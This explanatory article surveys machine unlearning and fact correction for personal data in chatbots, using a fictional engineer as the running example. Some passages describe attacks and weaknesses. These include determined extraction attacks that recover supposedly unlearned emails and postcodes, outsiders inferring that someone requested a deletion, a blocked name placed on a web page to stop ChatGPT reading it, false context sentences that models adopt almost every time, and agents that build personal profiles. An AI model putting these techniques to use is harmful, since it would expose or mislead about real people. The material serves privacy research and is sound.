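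The result depends heavily on the counting rule. If one successful wording is enough to count a fact as memorised, LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised more than 80% of the facts about well-known people for every property. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may fit data protection law better, since the legal test is whether someone could reasonably get the data out. Even the lesser-known people had a Wikidata entry, which Haldwick may not. She would also have to think of each fact before she could test for it.

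A removal request based on guesswork can fail by listing too few facts or too many. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented people and then tried to remove five of each person's facts. The average probability of the right answers fell from 0.995 to 0.31 for the listed facts and from 0.996 to 0.62 for the other five. The unlisted facts faded only because the whole model had got worse, since the probability also fell to 0.66 for facts about people not covered by any request.

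The researchers then added five facts per person that the model had never learned to the list of facts to erase. This time the probability for uninvolved people fell to 0.41. The procedure changes weights even when there is nothing to erase, and other people's facts depend on those weights. Haldwick may therefore do more damage by listing everything about herself to be safe than by listing only what she has seen the chatbot write.

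Kim and colleagues propose using the model to produce the list. Their system prompts it for facts about the person, splits the answers into single claims, asks for further details and keeps the claims the model repeats consistently. These can include false claims, so the system could catch an invented conviction that appears every time, but not a wrong birthday that changes with each answer.

### What would count as success

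The natural standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the data to be removed. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, therefore defines exact unlearning as producing the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition. Approximate unlearning aims for a result close to retraining, usually without a guarantee.

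Retraining meets the standard by definition, but the developer would have to repeat a run over trillions of words to remove a few sentences. Doing this for even a small fraction of the removal requests Google gets for its search results would be unmanageable. The developer would also have to find every document that mentions the person. It could leave those documents out of the training data for its next model, but people would keep using the current one until then.

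### Two ways to change the weights

Gradient ascent is the simplest method, and it runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for a question and its answer is

loss = −log(probability of the answer)

The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights against it. To remove Haldwick's university, gradient ascent moves them along it:

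new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

If the model gives the right university a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure keeps changing the weights to raise it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The same weights support other facts and the model's grammar, so the model may write nonsense if the developer doesn't stop in time. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on data the model should keep.

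*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler method, known as NPO. It adapts preference training, in which people compare two responses and the model learns to favour the better one. NPO drops the better response and treats the fact to be forgotten as the worse one. The procedure lowers

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a number that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero, so does this loss, and it cannot go any lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this limit with making the method more stable.

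The formula also gives the strength of each push relative to gradient ascent, which is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. If β is 0.5 and the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, r^β is 0.1 and NPO pushes only 18% as hard as gradient ascent. With a β close to zero, the push hardly weakens, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method then turns into gradient ascent.

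Both methods make the true answer unlikely without specifying what the model should write instead. A user who asks where Haldwick studied may get gibberish, a refusal or the wrong university.

### Practising on invented authors

To test unlearning methods, researchers need to know exactly what a model has learned, and they need a model retrained without the removed data for comparison. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) meets both needs with invented people. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors who don't exist, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained existing models on the full set. The task is to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. No other document mentions them, so the researchers know where every fact came from. They can make the comparison model by training the original model on only the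 remaining authors, which takes little compute.

In a first draft, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors a birth year in the 1970s, a university education and a "magical" style, and often used words like tides, shadows and whispers in their book titles. The team then specified details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance to get more varied profiles.

TOFU tests models on questions about the forgotten authors, the remaining ones, real authors and general facts, which shows how far any damage spreads. For each question about a forgotten author, it also compares the probability the model gives a reworded correct answer with the probabilities it gives five false ones. This shows whether the model still rates the truth as more likely, even if it no longer repeats the old answer. A statistical test then compares the results with those of the model trained without that author.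 None of the four methods in the original paper did well. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

Maini and colleagues meant their invented authors to stand in for a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They left out famous people because it is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean. But a TOFU model learns about each author from 20 neat questions at the end of its training. A commercial model might have picked up Haldwick's details from a staff page, a trade magazine and the minutes of a council meeting, along with facts about everyone else in those documents. TOFU also gives each method a complete and accurate forget set, which Haldwick could not supply. None of its question sets is designed to test how forgetting one person affects the model's answers about a namesake.

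### Shallow forgetting

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on real people's data. The researchers took personal details, such as email addresses, from about 500,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, on the emails and some news articles, then applied the unlearning methods. Afterwards they tried to get the details back, first by asking the model for them and later by more determined means, including changing the model further.

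The table shows some of the results when the forget set was a fifth of the personal data. The last column shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on questions about the news articles, which it was supposed to retain.

| Model | Details recovered by asking | Details recovered by a determined attempt | Score on retained news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
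| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO would pass a test consisting only of questions, but a determined attempt to extract the data recovered nearly as much from them as from the original model. The retrained model shows that some recovery is good guessing, since an email address can often be worked out from a name and an employer. Guessing accounts for about 13%, far short of the 54% recovered.

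Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting. For 15 of the 19 methods, the two recovery rates differed by more than 50 percentage points. The model processes text through 28 layers in sequence. NPO left the internal patterns almost unchanged until layer 24, so it mostly altered the last steps before the output. RMU, which scrambles the patterns in the middle layers, came closest to the retrained model, but it cut the score on retained news by more than two-thirds.

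Training a model to decline to answer did not remove the facts either. After training on "I don't know" answers, the model revealed slightly more in reply to direct questions than it had before. After DPO, which trains the model to prefer some other answer to the true one, direct questions revealed none of the facts, but a determined attempt still recovered almost all of them. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a person's data has been removed from the model.

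The researchers got a better balance by moving the later layers back toward their state before the model had learned the emails. Determined attempts to extract the details then recovered about a third of them, and the news score held up at 27.7. A commercial developer could seldom use this method, because its model learns facts about people throughout training, so no earlier version lacks only those facts.

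In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tested five unlearning methods. After one method, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense that contained no postcode, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes. Hu and colleagues describe their audit as simple and expect better ones to find more.

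The model was trained on each of these facts in four wordings until it had learned them, so less may be recoverable from a model that was trained on Haldwick's postcode once. Recovery of this kind also takes more access than an ordinary chatbot user has, so it is less of a concern for a closed commercial model than for an open one, which anyone can download and alter.

### Facts without names, and damage to other people

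Most unlearning tests name the person in the question. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes someone without naming them, and the model has to pick another fact about that person from several options. For Haldwick, the question might be which university the engineer who rebuilt the harbour wall attended. Maharjan and Liu used 300 questions and answers about Elon Musk to make two open models, each with eight billion weights, forget him. They then tested each model only on the indirect questions it had answered correctly before the unlearning.

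| Model and method | Indirect questions still right | Musk's name in the model's reasoning | Related knowledge still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

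Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning usually identified Musk as the subject of the question and included his name. Llama 3 lost more of the targeted information, but it also lost about half or more of its information about neighbouring subjects, compared with about a quarter for Qwen3.

When Maharjan and Liu repeated the test with other names from technology, tennis and acting, the model named the popular ones in over 74% of its reasoning. It never named the obscure ones, yet it still got 60% to 90% of the indirect questions right. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. But a search of the output for the forgotten names would have found nothing wrong.

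In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in the measures researchers use to assess forgetting, although they did not test personal data. They had models forget a fantasy novel, toxic comments and text about biological weapons. In 61.1% of the scenarios, the measures gave noticeably different results for the deleted text and closely related new text, usually rating the related text as less thoroughly forgotten.

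The damage to other people's data doesn't follow any connection a person would recognise. After one version of gradient ascent on the Enron data, a determined attempt recovered 53.1% of the details on the forget list and 53.3% of the details not on it. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between whether people had emailed each other and whether forgetting spread between them. The spread was better predicted by how similarly two facts change the weights during training (a correlation of 0.73). Kim and colleagues likewise found that removing some facts about a person had no special effect on the other facts about them. Deleting Haldwick's job title may therefore leave her degree intact but make a stranger's phone number harder to recover.

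### Showing that a deletion happened

Haldwick can't examine the weights herself, so she needs some evidence that the developer has acted. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) adds such evidence to the usual criteria for unlearning. None of the eleven methods it compared on the TOFU benchmark met all four criteria.

| Criterion | Methods that met it | Partly met it | Failed |
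|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets the requested data | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| The model keeps its other knowledge | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Outsiders can't tell that someone had data deleted | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The developer can show that it deleted the data | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the only method that kept the model's other knowledge, but it let outsiders tell that data had been deleted. Negative preference optimization (NPO) failed only at keeping that knowledge. Gradient ascent did not fully meet any of the criteria.

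The evidence takes the form of an audit score, which is the average fall in log-probability between the original model and the changed one. Suppose the name of Haldwick's university consists of three tokens, the small pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. The first token's log-probability was −0.1 in the original model and is −6.1 in the changed one, a gap of 6. The gaps for the other two tokens are 5 and 7, so the audit score is

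(6 + 5 + 7) ÷ 3 = 6

With natural logarithms, a fall of 6 means a token has become about 400 times less likely. The developer calculates the same score for data that nobody asked to remove, and this score should be close to zero. A method meets the criterion if the scores reliably separate the two kinds of data.

A high score shows that the developer's changes affected Haldwick's data in particular, but not that the data is gone. The Enron experiments showed that a model can still hold information in its earlier layers after the answer has become very unlikely. Only someone with both models can calculate the score, so Haldwick would have to trust the developer or an outside auditor. The developer also has to keep the original model, which contains the data she wanted deleted.

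Evidence of deletion can also reveal that someone asked for it. A model that never learned about Haldwick would treat her name like any other unfamiliar name, but one that has unlearned her may respond with gibberish, an odd refusal or unusual uncertainty. A stranger could compare its answers about her with its answers about invented people and conclude from the difference that the model once held information about her and that she wanted it removed. If her prospective landlord did this, he might assume she was hiding something worse than a conviction for stealing a coat.

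Tiwary and colleagues measured this conflict. When a method left too little evidence, they trained further until the average gap for deleted data reached about 6. This made the deletions easier for outsiders to detect. An outsider's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for certainty, rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent and from 0.11 to 0.26 for another method.

To hide the deletions again, the researchers used the original model to draft each answer. The system calculates the draft's audit score and, if the score is too high, discards the draft and has the model try again without the words that raised the score. This reduced the outsider's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods, and on TOFU the average results improved on every criterion. But on a set of news articles, where the deleted and retained texts had more in common, the score for keeping other knowledge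 fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

With this arrangement, the company's product still runs on the model that memorised Haldwick's data. Hu and colleagues point out that changing only the prompt or the way a system picks its words doesn't remove any data. The changed model serves as a detector, and the whole system is an elaborate output filter.

### Blocking the name instead

ChatGPT has used a much cruder filter. In late November 2024, users found that it could not write the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, it stopped partway through its reply, deleted the text and showed an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.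 It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and fixed the problem for that name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names, including Brian Hood's, still triggered the error.

Hood's case shows why a company might want such a filter. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). A name filter works at once, costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to find out what the weights contain. It would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation under his name.

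But the filter matches only a name, which many people can share. Internet users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild had asked for the block. ZME Science reports that he denied it and said he had never had any contact with ChatGPT, and also mentions a historian called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, after which the chatbot would not acknowledge the name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* points out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and warns that someone could add a blocked name to a web page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page. If OpenAI blocked "Nora Haldwick" at the engineer's request, it would also block every answer about the swimmer.

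The block drew attention to the people it may have been meant to protect. Within days, journalists had published lists of the blocked names and were guessing at the reasons. One guess was that people had asked to be forgotten under European law. The guesses were hard to check. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error.

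A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular claim, which would spare some people who share the name and leave other facts about the person available. The filter would have to detect that claim in any wording, and OpenAI told Max Schrems that it could not block his incorrect birthday without also blocking other information about him.

Xu and colleagues warn that search indexes, caches and an AI agent's stored memories can bring information back after a developer has removed it from the model's weights. For example, if the port's old staff page is still online, a chatbot with search can still read Haldwick's details there.

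## Correcting or deleting a fact in the sources a model reads

Supporters of retrieval argue that it makes errors easier to fix, because anyone can edit a document but nobody can reliably edit a single fact in a model's weights. The argument holds up well for a few small experimental models that keep their facts in a database, but only partly for chatbots that search the web. Correcting a page often changes a chatbot's answer, but old copies of the page can delay the change by a day or more, and a chatbot sometimes gives the old version even when it has found the new one.

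### Keeping facts out of the weights

With ordinary retrieval, a model that trained on a page about a politician may still reproduce the page's contents after someone deletes it. Limited memory language models are meant to prevent this by keeping facts in a database instead of in the model's weights.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the design in May 2025 in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, at first calling it "large memory". They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used the cleaned-up results to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens. They stored each fact as a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value.

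Take Ilse Marvane, a fictional fisheries minister, and the sentence "Before entering parliament, Marvane worked for Brackwater Shipping". The software stores an entry with Marvane as the subject, "former employer" as the relation and Brackwater Shipping as the value. It also inserts a database lookup into the sentence, just before the company's name. The model then trains on the sentence with

loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens except the retrieved values)

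Suppose the model gives "Brackwater" a probability of one in a thousand. In ordinary training, that token would add about 6.9 to the loss, and training would adjust the weights to make "Brackwater" more likely after Marvane's name. Here the token adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorise it. The tokens of the lookup still count toward the loss, so the model learns when to look something up and what to search for.

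When the finished model writes about Marvane's career, it produces a special token and a short query, such as her name and "former employer". The system finds the database entry closest in meaning to the query and inserts that entry's value, and then the model continues.

The largest of these models had 382 million weights and a database of 54.6 million facts. On FActScore, the biography test, Wikipedia supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. LLaMA2-7B, with about 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0%. To make a model forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, Zhao and colleagues only had to delete those authors' entries from the database. The resulting model passed TOFU's statistical comparison with a model that had never learned about those authors, and its answers about everyone else got no worse.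 Negative preference optimization, which changes the weights, did some damage in the same test.

The design has drawbacks. When Zhao and colleagues gave an ordinary model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each question, it did slightly worse than a limited memory model on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much better at completing short factual statements (75.8% against 58.7%). An entry with three parts also leaves little room for qualifications. For example, "Marvane, convicted of, fraud" may be accurate but omit that she won her appeal.

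Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues released in July 2026, uses a looser format. Its database holds phrases copied directly from documents. The system searches it using the model's internal state at the point where a fact belongs, instead of a written query. To train this search, the researchers paired each phrase with a question it answers and taught the model to produce similar internal states for the question and for the point in a sentence where the phrase belongs.

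They built versions with 135 million and 360 million weights. The larger one scored 34.2% on FActScore, against 22.9% for a rebuilt version of the older design and 10.0% for an ordinary model. It answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a hard factual test, where the ordinary model answered 0.3%. Training on web text as well as Wikipedia raised this to 21.7%, above the public leaderboard score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. These results are impressive for a model this small, but it still got about two-thirds of the claims in its biographies wrong, which is too many for a chatbot.

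Testing Co-LMLM with its database turned off gives some idea of what remains in its weights. Its score on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, fell from 46.5% to 13.5%, so the model clearly depends on the database. But the ordinary model of the same size scored only 16.2%, which suggests there was little memorised knowledge to keep out at this scale. On biographies, Co-LMLM without its database still scored 18.7%, higher than the ordinary model. These totals can't show whether a particular deleted fact is gone from the weights.

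### One deleted fact under three conditions

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked deletions one fact at a time. They asked the original project's 382-million-weight model each question under three conditions, which would work as follows for Marvane's former employer.

1. **Full database, search on.** The model looks up Marvane's former employer, finds the entry and answers "Brackwater Shipping". This shows whether the model could answer before the deletion.
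2. **Fact deleted, search on.** The auditors delete the entry and every equivalent one, such as an entry for "I. Marvane" and "previous job", and check that none remains. The model looks up the same thing. If another entry lists Brackwater Shipping as the fisheries minister's "career before politics", the search may return that instead, and the model gives the deleted answer again.
3. **Fact deleted, search off.** The model has to answer from its weights. If it still produces "Brackwater Shipping", the weights contain the fact or the model guessed it. If it produces anything else, the correct answer in the second condition came from the database.

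Comparing only the first two conditions would show that the fact had survived, but not where. The third condition shows whether the training failed, which the developer would have to fix in the model, or the deletion was incomplete, which whoever runs the database can fix.

The July 2026 audit covered 12,228 deletions: 2,038 facts, each tested with six wordings of a question. With search off, the model returned the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14 times, seemingly for very well-known subjects. With search on, the results depended on the database. Raeesi and Roed used the original Wikipedia database and also built small ones about countries, politicians and sports. They made four versions of each small database, each designed to make deletion fail in a different way.

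| Database | Contents | Right before deletion | Deleted answer recovered with search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Facts from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Also similar facts with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Also other facts with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

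The 0.7% for the original database is 4 cases out of 600. The 13.6% is an average of very different results. In the countries version of the Noise database, the model recovered about 35% of the deleted answers. In the politicians version it recovered none, but it had answered almost none of those questions correctly before the deletion, so this result is not evidence of successful forgetting. In the other three politician databases, the model recovered about 5% to 6%.

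The low figure for the weights also needs some caution, because Raeesi and Roed only asked the model questions, and the Enron tests showed that questions can miss facts that more determined attempts recover. Such attempts should recover less from a limited memory model, since its training discourages storing the facts. When Zhao and colleagues trained one on TOFU's invented authors, the loss on the answers stayed high throughout, which suggests that the model wasn't learning them. Nobody has yet tried attacks like those in the Enron study on it.

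Deleting a fact can also cause the model to give a wrong answer. In this audit, when no entry was similar enough to the query, the system returned the nearest one anyway. After the auditors deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model answered "New York City", taken from an entry about the country's largest city. Similarly, a question about Marvane's former employer might bring up her husband's. A system that handles facts about people should return nothing in such a case, and its model should be able to say that it doesn't know.

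Raeesi and Roed suggest either deleting every entry close in meaning to the target, or storing each fact once and making every alternative wording point to that record. The second option looks safer for facts about people. If a harbour engineer and a swimmer are both named Nora Haldwick, the entries about where they went to university are very close in meaning, and deleting by similarity could remove both.

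### From one database to the open web

These results don't show that correcting a web page makes a commercial chatbot stop repeating a claim. The models in the tests were tiny, and the researchers controlled every entry the models could read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have facts about people in their weights and search a web that nobody controls. Even with a limited memory model, deleting a database entry doesn't change the page it came from, so the entry will return if the operator rebuilds the database from the same pages.

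Suppose a newspaper reports that auditors investigated Haldwick over missing money at the port, when they had only interviewed her along with everyone else in her department. The newspaper agrees to correct the article, but the correction has to go through several steps before it reaches someone who asks a chatbot about her.

| Step | Who controls it | What Haldwick can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | The newspaper | Ask for a correction |
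| Copies and articles that repeat the story | The owner of each site | Find each one and ask again |
| Search index | The search company | Request an update once the page has changed |
| Chatbot's stored copy of the page | The AI company | Wait |
| Answer | The AI company, and partly the user who words the question | Complain to the company |

Copies are a problem even in academic publishing, where the system for withdrawing bad work is unusually organised. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked up 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. The catalogue OpenAlex marked 392 of them as retracted, yet later work had cited 212 of them a year or more after the retraction. Of 24 such citations that the study confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results. No such catalogue covers newspaper stories like the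 one about the harbour engineer, so the editors of a trade site that repeated the accusation may never learn of the correction.

Google's *Refresh outdated content* help page explains that deleted material can still appear in search results because the page description or the stored copy is out of date. Haldwick can ask Google for an update without the newspaper's help, but only after the article has changed. If the accusation is still on the live page, Google denies the request and tells her to contact the site's webmaster, according to its *Denials for refresh outdated content or SafeSearch label requests*. The tool for these requests updates only Google's own result and removes nothing from the web, according to Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* page. A legal right to have results removed is a separate route.

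A chatbot may then use a copy of the article that its developer stored earlier. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long such copies last. Between September and November 2026, they put up test pages containing secret codes, asked search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them, then changed the pages and asked again. The codes showed which version each answer came from, and the server's log showed whether the tool had fetched the page again.

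OpenAI's answers began to show the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. About 60% of OpenAI's answers still gave the old version even after a fresh fetch of the page. To see whether this happened on real websites, the researchers asked repeatedly about published numbers that only go up, such as a count that changes every few minutes. In their main examples, Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

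All three companies with stored copies used them to answer other customers' questions, so one person's question on Monday morning could determine which version of the article a stranger gets that afternoon. Chen and colleagues ran these timing tests through developer interfaces, but found the same sharing between users of the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

The newspaper can do little to speed this up. Websites can attach a Cache-Control instruction that sets how long others may reuse a copy or forbids them to store one. OpenAI's and xAI's tools behaved the same way under all 19 settings the researchers tried. Anthropic's tool did too until mid-October, when it began to fetch test pages again if the setting forbade storage.

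A chatbot may also miss a correction because of how the newspaper publishes it. None of the three tools read text that a page adds through JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, so the chatbot won't see a correction notice that the newspaper's website inserts that way. xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page, so it would miss a notice at the bottom of a very long one. Taking the article down while the editors check it can also delay the chatbot from seeing the correction. After a test page returned an error and then came back, Anthropic's tool didn't fetch it again for as long as the researchers kept checking, up to about 11 hours, and its answers continued to describe the page as broken.

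A day's delay is short compared with the wait for a newly trained model, but it could still be too long if Haldwick's job interview is tomorrow. Readers also can't tell how old the chatbot's copy is, but Anthropic's tool gives developers the time it fetched each page, and a chatbot could show that time beside the citation.

### Search results that the model never opens

Even with a current search index, a chatbot may not read the corrected article. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. Nearly half were about named people, including athletes who had changed clubs, people who had died and executives who had left their jobs. Each fact had an old and a new value, so the researchers could tell when a model gave an outdated answer.

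In one test on 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

With OpenAI's search tool, Luna based 53.6% of its answers only on the short excerpts in the search results. It was still right on 93.5% of the plain questions. To compare models fairly, the researchers gave Luna and six other model setups the same ten saved results for each fact. Answers based only on excerpts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For athletes' clubs, the rates among the open models were 20.2% and 2.1%. The excerpts often contained both the old club and the new one. At least one result gave the old club for 70% of the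 athletes, and at least one gave the new club for 72%.

Opening a page may not fully explain the difference, because models may skip that step more often on questions that are harder for other reasons. But the result gives Haldwick a reason to care about the excerpt as well as the article. If Google still shows the sentence about the investigation under the headline, a chatbot could repeat it without reading the corrected text.

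Outdated answers also tended to come with citations that contradicted them. When Walters and colleagues asked the model for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 up-to-date ones. A reader who opened the link for an outdated answer would therefore usually find the correction.

### When the correction contradicts the model's memory

Correcting an article does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Depending on the model, they answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. New training may not solve this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched a collection of academic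 papers used for training and found about one in three of the retracted papers it looked for. A chatbot that reads Haldwick's corrected article may therefore still have the uncorrected version in its memory.

When a source contradicts a model's memory, which one the model follows depends a good deal on whether it has already answered from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Given only that sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and were then shown the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

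In that second situation, the models were less likely to accept the source's version when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 accepted it 94.6% of the time for the most obscure third of the subjects and 71.0% for the best known. Claude's results were almost the same. This is fairly good news for Haldwick. A model probably has only a faint memory of a story about her, so it should accept a correction, though it would accept a hoax about her just as easily. A false story about a minister that hundreds of websites have repeated would be harder to correct.

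Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models in the study followed the document every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document in 6% to 12% of cases. A developer who enforces a source requirement by telling the model to use only its sources would help corrections reach its answers, but would also help false information get through. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from made-up conflicts like these don't reliably carry over to systems that retrieve real documents.

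*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 smaller open models on conflicts between their memory and the text they were given, covering capitals, athletes' sports, company founders and similar facts. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though this varied between model families. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. One wording began with "Of course", which suggests that a user who assumes the uncorrected fact is true could get a different answer from one who asks neutrally.

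All 31 models were more likely to adopt a new claim when a coherent passage supported it than when a single sentence stated it. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't test newspaper corrections, but their finding suggests that rewriting the article would work better than adding a one-line correction beneath the old text. Rewriting also removes the accusation from the article.

Facts about people may be harder to update than these experiments imply. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, describes tests that included facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models were least likely to accept new text about these kinds of facts, and the kind of fact predicted their resistance better than the subject's fame did. Jeripity Venkata found that fame was the better predictor, but mostly tested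 facts that never change, such as who directed a film. Jobs, marriages and the outcomes of court cases are more like the changing or disputed facts in the keynote.

Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to see how a model can still give an old answer after reading a page that contradicts it. They gave each model a list of facts that named a footballer's former club, followed by his current Wikipedia page, and tracked how strongly each layer favoured either club. When Qwen3-8B got the answer wrong, some of the later layers favoured the new club, which shows that the page had affected the model, but the preference switched to the old club just before the output. Because the list named the old club, the model may have been repeating the prompt as well as its memory.

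Giving the model the right page directly prevented most of these errors. In a test on athletes who had changed clubs, Gemma-4-31B accepted an outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to choose from search results, and it opened no pages in those 14. It accepted none when the researchers put the athlete's page into the prompt. The same change cut GPT-OSS-20B's errors from 11 of 47 cases to 1 of 50, but those of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Haldwick could paste the corrected article into her own conversation with a chatbot, but she can't do that for an employer who asks a chatbot about her.

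## Deciding what to disclose about a person and checking that decision

A source can support a claim that a chatbot still shouldn't make. A corrected article can make a chatbot's answer about Nora Haldwick, the fictional harbour engineer, accurate, but she may still not want her landlord to get that answer. The court file on the coat she stole at nineteen proves her conviction. Under contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by the setting the information came from, the chatbot should still leave the conviction out of a reply to the landlord. But a chatbot can name the current fisheries minister from memory without harming anyone. A rule that only requires sources would let the chatbot disclose the conviction but stop it from naming the minister from memory.

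Checking a decision to disclose something also takes more evidence than checking a citation. Anyone can compare a cited page with the claim. To judge whether the chatbot should have made the claim, a reviewer needs to know what the user asked, what else the chatbot found and which rule it followed, and most of that never appears in the answer.

### How search widens exposure

A model's memory holds little about most people, which gives private individuals some accidental protection, but search removes much of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured the effect on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. They gave various AI systems each person's name and main affiliation, asked for a profile, and had people check every fact returned.

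| System | Refused | Facts per person | Facts that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots without search | 0–97% | 3–8 | 0–7% |
| Chatbots with search | 0% | 4–11 | 3–71% |
| Chatbots with search and longer reasoning | 0% | 3–17 | 2–92% |
| Deep research modes | 0%, except one at 100% | 5–18 | 1–57% |
| Agent built for profiling | 3–30% | 19–101 | 78–93% |
| Human experts | – | 15 | 100% |

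Without search, four of the five chatbots got no facts right. With search, none of them refused to answer. GPT-4o did best, getting 71% of its facts right, or 92% when it could reason for longer, but several others stayed below 10%. For the person described, those chatbots may be no better with search, since nearly all the claims they made were wrong.

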